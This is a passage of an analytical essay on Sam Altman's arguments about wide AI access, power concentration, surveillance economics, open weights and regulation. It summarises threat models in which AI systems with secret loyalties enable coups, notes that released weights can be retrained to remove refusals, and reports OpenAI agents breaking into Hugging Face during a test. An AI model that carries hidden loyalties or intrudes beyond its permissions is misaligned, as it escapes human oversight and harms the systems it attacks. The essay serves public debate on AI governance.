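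A fund large enough to matter would also make people and governments depend on the technology industry. Futurism objected that it would tie people's wellbeing to the industry's booms and busts, when governments could expand unemployment insurance or basic income instead. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, described it as enrolling every citizen in an AI mutual fund. A government that relies on AI profits to pay its citizens also has a reason to go easy on the companies that earn them. Spreading investments across the whole economy would reduce both problems, but it would also weaken the link to AI that is the fund's purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* cites funds in Norway and Alaska as models but leaves open how to finance a new one and who would run it.

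Critics also doubted OpenAI's sincerity. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected reactions to the paper. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, thought the ideas were sound but familiar, and saw a gap between naming solutions and building the means to carry them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", arguing that changes this large would need political effort that OpenAI was not offering. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank agreed with OpenAI that governments were behind, but said the company with the most at stake should not control the discussion.

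OpenAI's record on public compute gives the doubters some support. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Salvaggio points out that the bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. The bill also contained safety rules, so OpenAI may have objected to those, or to a single state making them. Still, CalCompute was a concrete plan to give people compute they could not otherwise afford, while the Right to AI is so far only a proposal.

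### The frontier keeps moving

On Altman's premises, the price of a given level of AI can fall quickly while the best AI stays out of reach. Suppose a student spends $100 on a problem and a company spends $10 million, or 100,000 times as much. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, and each tenfold increase counts as one step, the company is five steps ahead. If prices fall tenfold each year, the same budgets buy both of them one more step a year, so the student's AI keeps improving but stays five years behind the company's. And if the value of each further step keeps increasing, as Altman also claims, the five-step gap is worth more every year.

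The Navier–Stokes proof is a real example. According to 虎嗅网, Altman told Collison that it cost about $10 million in compute and that OpenAI had spent hundreds of millions on mathematics altogether. He bet that within a year OpenAI could find the proof again for $100,000, a hundredth of the cost. If the price then fell tenfold a year, a student could repeat the discovery for $10 in 2031, five years after the proof was published.

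The agents ran on an advanced model that was not available to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), so even an outsider with $10 million could not have bought the same attempt.

People without access to frontier AI can still benefit from what it produces. Anyone can read the Navier–Stokes proof without paying for the compute behind it, and Altman told Collison that all of humanity should share basic scientific knowledge. He also said that OpenAI had more results than the roughly 700 proofs it had published and was still deciding how to handle them. The public gets such discoveries when their owner decides to release them. Businesses usually keep what they learn to themselves.

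Altman himself worried about unequal access to compute. He said that a few years ago it was hard to usefully spend more than a dollar of compute on a problem, so a rich user had little advantage. Now a user can put 10,000 teams of agents on one task. If one company can spend $10,000 on a job and its rival can spend $100,000, he thought the rival would obviously win, and he called the allocation of compute a big question for society. He also thought the gap between ordinary users and the most advanced ones was widening.

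According to OpenAI's data on business customers, firms in the top tenth by usage generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as the median firm in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI attributed the gap to better tools, training and redesigned work as well as access, so an equal compute budget would not close all of it.

A budget would close even less of the gap if it covered only older or weaker models. Lehane wrote that the Right to AI does not include "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". Under that definition, a person could receive their full token budget and still be unable to run the model that found the proof.

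## Does wide access to AI prevent concentrated power, and what does it cost in safety?

Altman had political as well as economic reasons for wanting everyone to have capable AI. In *Three Observations* he presented wide access as a defence against tyranny that was worth some loss of safety. The defence works best against a company or politician still trying to gain power, because courts, rivals and journalists with similar tools can resist, but it does much less against a government that already commands the police. The loss of safety looks bearable where the harm is limited and people can repair it. But wide access does nothing to keep AI systems under human control, a danger the post left out.

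### Are there only two paths?

Altman concludes that OpenAI should lean towards empowerment to avoid the "other likely path" of authoritarian surveillance. This follows only if restricting access makes a surveillance state more likely, widening access makes it less likely, and no third outcome matters enough to change the choice.

All of these assumptions are doubtful. Democracies restrict explosives and medicines without becoming police states, and a company that withholds a model because it could help someone make a pathogen doesn't give any government a new power to spy. Wide access could even lead to surveillance. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that if a technology lets small groups cause mass destruction, governments may be able to prevent that destruction only by watching everyone.

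Altman had offered a similar choice before. In July 2024, according to Fortune (2024), he wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between a "democratic" AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. Choosing which countries lead does little to settle how much freedom an American company should give its users, because the United States could stay ahead with strict safety rules or fall behind without any.

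### Cheap AI also makes surveillance cheap

Suppose a government wants to read everything its 50 million citizens say and write, about 20,000 words each per day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the job would take 8.3 million readers, or one for every six citizens. An AI model would have to process about 1.3 trillion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens (an assumed price for a small model), that would cost about $49 million a year, plus the cost of recording and transcribing speech. If prices fall tenfold a year, as Altman expects, the reading would cost about $5 million the next year. Falling prices, which he hopes will give everyone access to AI, also remove the labour shortage that used to limit mass surveillance.

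A government still needs people to act on what it learns. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even the most powerful rulers have depended on the cooperation of many others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign, leak or work slowly. If AI systems can do these jobs, a ruler no longer needs their cooperation. The paper describes how a small group could use such systems to take over even an established democracy. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer could build secret loyalties into a system that the army later adopts. A few people could also have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

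Access helps with that last danger. If the legislature, the courts and the opposition have AI as good as the president's, they are more likely to notice and resist a plot. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing capabilities among independent institutions for this reason. But giving everyone an AI assistant doesn't make robot soldiers disobey orders. Protesters have sometimes won by persuading the police to stand aside, which becomes much harder when the police are robots that obey only one leader.

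An assistant can also expose its user. If it runs in a company's data centre, the company may hold a record of the user's plans and worries, and a government can demand that record. A model with open weights can run on the user's own computer and leave no record with a company, which is a good political argument for releasing weights. But a government can run the same model on more computers and with everyone's data.

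Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. This would restrict some users to protect everyone else's freedom, so safety limits do not always reduce empowerment. Altman has accepted part of this reasoning. In a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, he said that tools alone were not enough for a democratic future and that people also needed agency and collective power.

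### The danger that Altman left out

In February 2025, Mowshowitz objected mainly that the post ignored the risk from AI itself. Altman had written that AGI was in one sense just another tool, and in another the start of astonishing economic growth. Mowshowitz replied that AI was already turning from a tool into agents that would compete with people and, by default, beat them at almost everything. The post did not mention the risk that people might lose control of such agents, even to argue that it was small or worth taking.

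Mowshowitz was angrier about Altman's remark that, "technically speaking", the road ahead looked fairly clear. Nobody had solved the problem of controlling systems smarter than people, and he thought Altman was pretending otherwise. He read the passage on authoritarian governments as a way to dismiss precautions, since anyone who asks for restraint then appears to be helping tyrants. He also doubted that the vision would work even if the technical problems were solved, because people with unlimited genius at their command would be under pressure to let the AI make their decisions, and some would direct it to fight other people's AI.

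Mowshowitz's central charge is right, but some of his criticism goes beyond what Altman wrote. He paraphrased the argument as a warning that China would win, but the post does not mention China. He took the "unpopular" decisions to be decisions to press ahead, but Altman was writing about decisions and limitations related to safety, which more naturally means restrictions on users. Altman may also have meant only that the road to more capable models was clear.

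In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). In May 2023 he proposed to Congress that an agency license the most powerful models and withdraw licences where necessary. In 2025 he still warned of unpopular limits but no longer said what they were meant to prevent.

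The omission became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. The break-in happened without a criminal user or an authoritarian government, and giving more people access to the model would not have prevented it. Later that month, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

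### When safety becomes a reason to hold power

Boaz Barak's essay *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) makes a better argument for wide access than Altman's post does. Barak works on AI safety at OpenAI, reviewed drafts of *Three Observations*, and wrote the essay after a discussion with Altman. He argues that better models need more and more computing power, so without deliberate effort only a few organisations will be able to afford the best ones. If people also come to believe that AI is too dangerous for the public, those organisations gain a moral reason to keep it to themselves. Barak compares this with the McCarthy era and the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, when the spies and terrorists were real but, in hindsight, did not justify the loss of liberty. He also doubts that centralised control can lead to a decentralised future, because bloody revolutions so often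 end in authoritarian rule.

The comparison with McCarthyism is a good reason to ask who gains from a safety rule, but it is less useful for deciding how much risk to accept. Americans could look back on McCarthyism because the country had survived both the spies and the response to them. Nobody may be able to look back on a permanent loss of control over AI, though a government with automated police might be just as permanent. A rule that sends outside inspectors into AI companies can reduce both dangers, while one that only keeps the public from using a model may reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of concentrated power.

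### What open weights cost

*Three Observations* suggested that OpenAI would need to open-source more. The company released two open-weight models later in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but Wheatley reported in August 2026 that its most powerful models remained closed. By then, most of the major Chinese developers were releasing open weights, so the public no longer depended on OpenAI for a capable model to download.

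A company that runs a model itself can close a criminal's account or add a safeguard. Once it releases the weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A criminal can then use the model to find security flaws without its safeguards. Keeping the weights private would not shut criminals out completely, because they can also use stolen accounts.

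Defenders use the same abilities. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Altman and Collison discussed serious flaws that AI had found in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Altman explained that people had not yet pointed the models at most of the code on the internet, and he expected many more discoveries. He thought AI might also make it practical to rebuild routers and operating systems from scratch, which would have seemed insane two years earlier.

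After someone finds a software flaw, the fix still has to be written and installed. If a million websites run the faulty code and 95% install the fix within a week, 50,000 are still vulnerable, and a cheap AI agent can try every one. A developer that controls access to its model can give the maintainers of important software a few weeks' head start. When the weights of an equally capable model are public, attackers and defenders start on the same day. Defenders are worse off in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software update takes to reach a server. The risk of open weights therefore depends on what a particular model can do, and a general preference for openness isn't enough to decide whether to release them.

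OpenAI's history supports a test-by-test approach, within limits. In April 2026 Altman recalled that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, a worry he called misplaced. The experience taught the company to release systems gradually and learn from the results. Gradual release works for harms that are visible and small enough to correct.

### How Altman's position moved

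Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had once worried about AI concentrating influence in a few companies, but that widespread use had eased the worry. The worry had returned by April 2026, when *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) described a choice between people holding power in a decentralised way and "a small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence. Unlike the earlier post, it does not include authoritarian governments in this choice. Altman also wants key decisions to be made through democratic processes, not only by AI companies.

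The same document changes OpenAI's default to caution when it is uncertain about safety, with limits relaxed as evidence comes in. In 2025 Altman had expected to lean further towards empowerment as AGI got closer. Now he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". By resilience he means society's ability to withstand new risks, for example through medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He also expected times when OpenAI would have to work with governments and competitors on serious safety problems before going further.

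In July, Altman again described a race between democracies and authoritarians (Stan, *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, 2026). That month he also proposed an American-led forum that would set AI standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed them (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). The forum would probably exclude authoritarian governments. Their citizens, whom the 2025 argument was supposed to help, could then lose access too.

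Altman told Senra in August that fear of losing control could itself concentrate power, because frightened people would give up a lot of liberty for safety. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* took him to mean that governments should not regulate AI. That reading is hard to reconcile with his support for legislation a few weeks earlier. In September he criticised both blind optimism and "doomerism" that people use to gain power or impose a worldview, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

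At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman named two main dangers: losing control of the future to AI and letting AI concentrate power in too few hands. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said companies should train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Empowering individuals was still one of his three principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), but he now put loss of control first, which was absent from his 2025 argument.

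Two weeks later Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his examples were hacks, scams and misuse, and that he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. So the two statements are compatible. Together they distinguish limited harms that society can absorb from catastrophes that must not happen even once, a distinction the 2025 post did not make.

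The line is difficult to apply in advance. In its commentary on the interview, 虎嗅网 points out that no one knows beforehand how bad a harmful event could get. An agent that enters a website without permission may do nothing more, or the intrusion may be the first sign of a much worse fault. Nor can anyone yet prove that a frontier model's catastrophic risk is below 0.1%, so in practice someone has to judge whether the developer's case is strong enough. In autumn 2026, that judgment was still largely OpenAI's. The company paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's alignment evaluation, and Altman declined to give Politico the specific measurements.

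### Many users, few providers

Altman promises to decentralise power, but according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, he wants many people to have access to AI without proposing that providers compete, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. The article also questions how democratic control would work when AI companies put millions into political lobbying. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a political action committee and later apologised to staff for the donation.

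OpenAI's rules for its models show the difference between using AI and controlling it. In the version that Parekh (2026) describes in the newsletter *AI*, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within those applications. Users can do a great deal, but they can't vote on the boundaries, and those who object can only switch to another provider, if there is one.

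The gap also affects Altman's preference for "a trillion AIs" over one superintelligence. In Parekh's summary of the argument, society is robust because many people check one another and cooperate, and many AIs might do the same. That might be true of independent systems, but a trillion copies of one model would share its mistakes and any secret loyalty its developer had put there, and they could all fail in the same way at once. Altman's argument therefore depends on having several independent developers even more than on having a trillion AIs.

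Koopman (2026), who runs the Abundance Institute, also fears concentrated power but blames regulation for it. In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, he argues that the international standards Altman requested at the UN would entrench the power of companies like OpenAI and add many bureaucrats. He writes that patrons decided what got made in the Renaissance, while the Industrial Revolution let ordinary people, such as bicycle mechanics like the Wright brothers, build and profit from new machines.

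The cost of computing is already a bigger barrier at the frontier than a safety test would be. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Politico's questions to Altman. But a regulator that can delay a release or refuse a licence could still hurt a small challenger more than a company with a large legal department. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in incumbents and should support developers of both open and closed models. He also opposes licences for models one or two generations behind the frontier, even if some bad things happen as a result. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that its proposed rules also cover only frontier models, so the two companies may disagree less than Altman suggests.

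An exemption for older models protects small developers, but it covers more capable models as newer ones are released. A model that needs testing in 2026 because it can attack important software may be exempt in 2027 because it is a generation behind, even though it is just as capable as before. This is safe only if defenders have by then fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress instead ties some powers to the size of the potential harm. According to 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, the Commerce Department could stop the training or use of AI that might cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

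In October Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. The one he favoured was an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He and two OpenAI colleagues had suggested such a body in 2023, with powers to inspect companies, require audits and track computing power and energy use. The "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the main AI companies or pool their work in one international laboratory. In the "Eliezer plan", one company would build AI that improves itself and use the resulting wealth to deprive every rival of computing power. Altman named it after the safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, though Yudkowsky has campaigned for an international halt. According to The News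 International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), Altman called this plan "terrible", and some employees took this as criticism of Anthropic.

None of the three paths relies on wide access to prevent concentrated power. The one Altman prefers would create a powerful new institution to watch the others, and every country that builds frontier models would have to take part. He told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote, and that for now it must not let its competitors gain on it.
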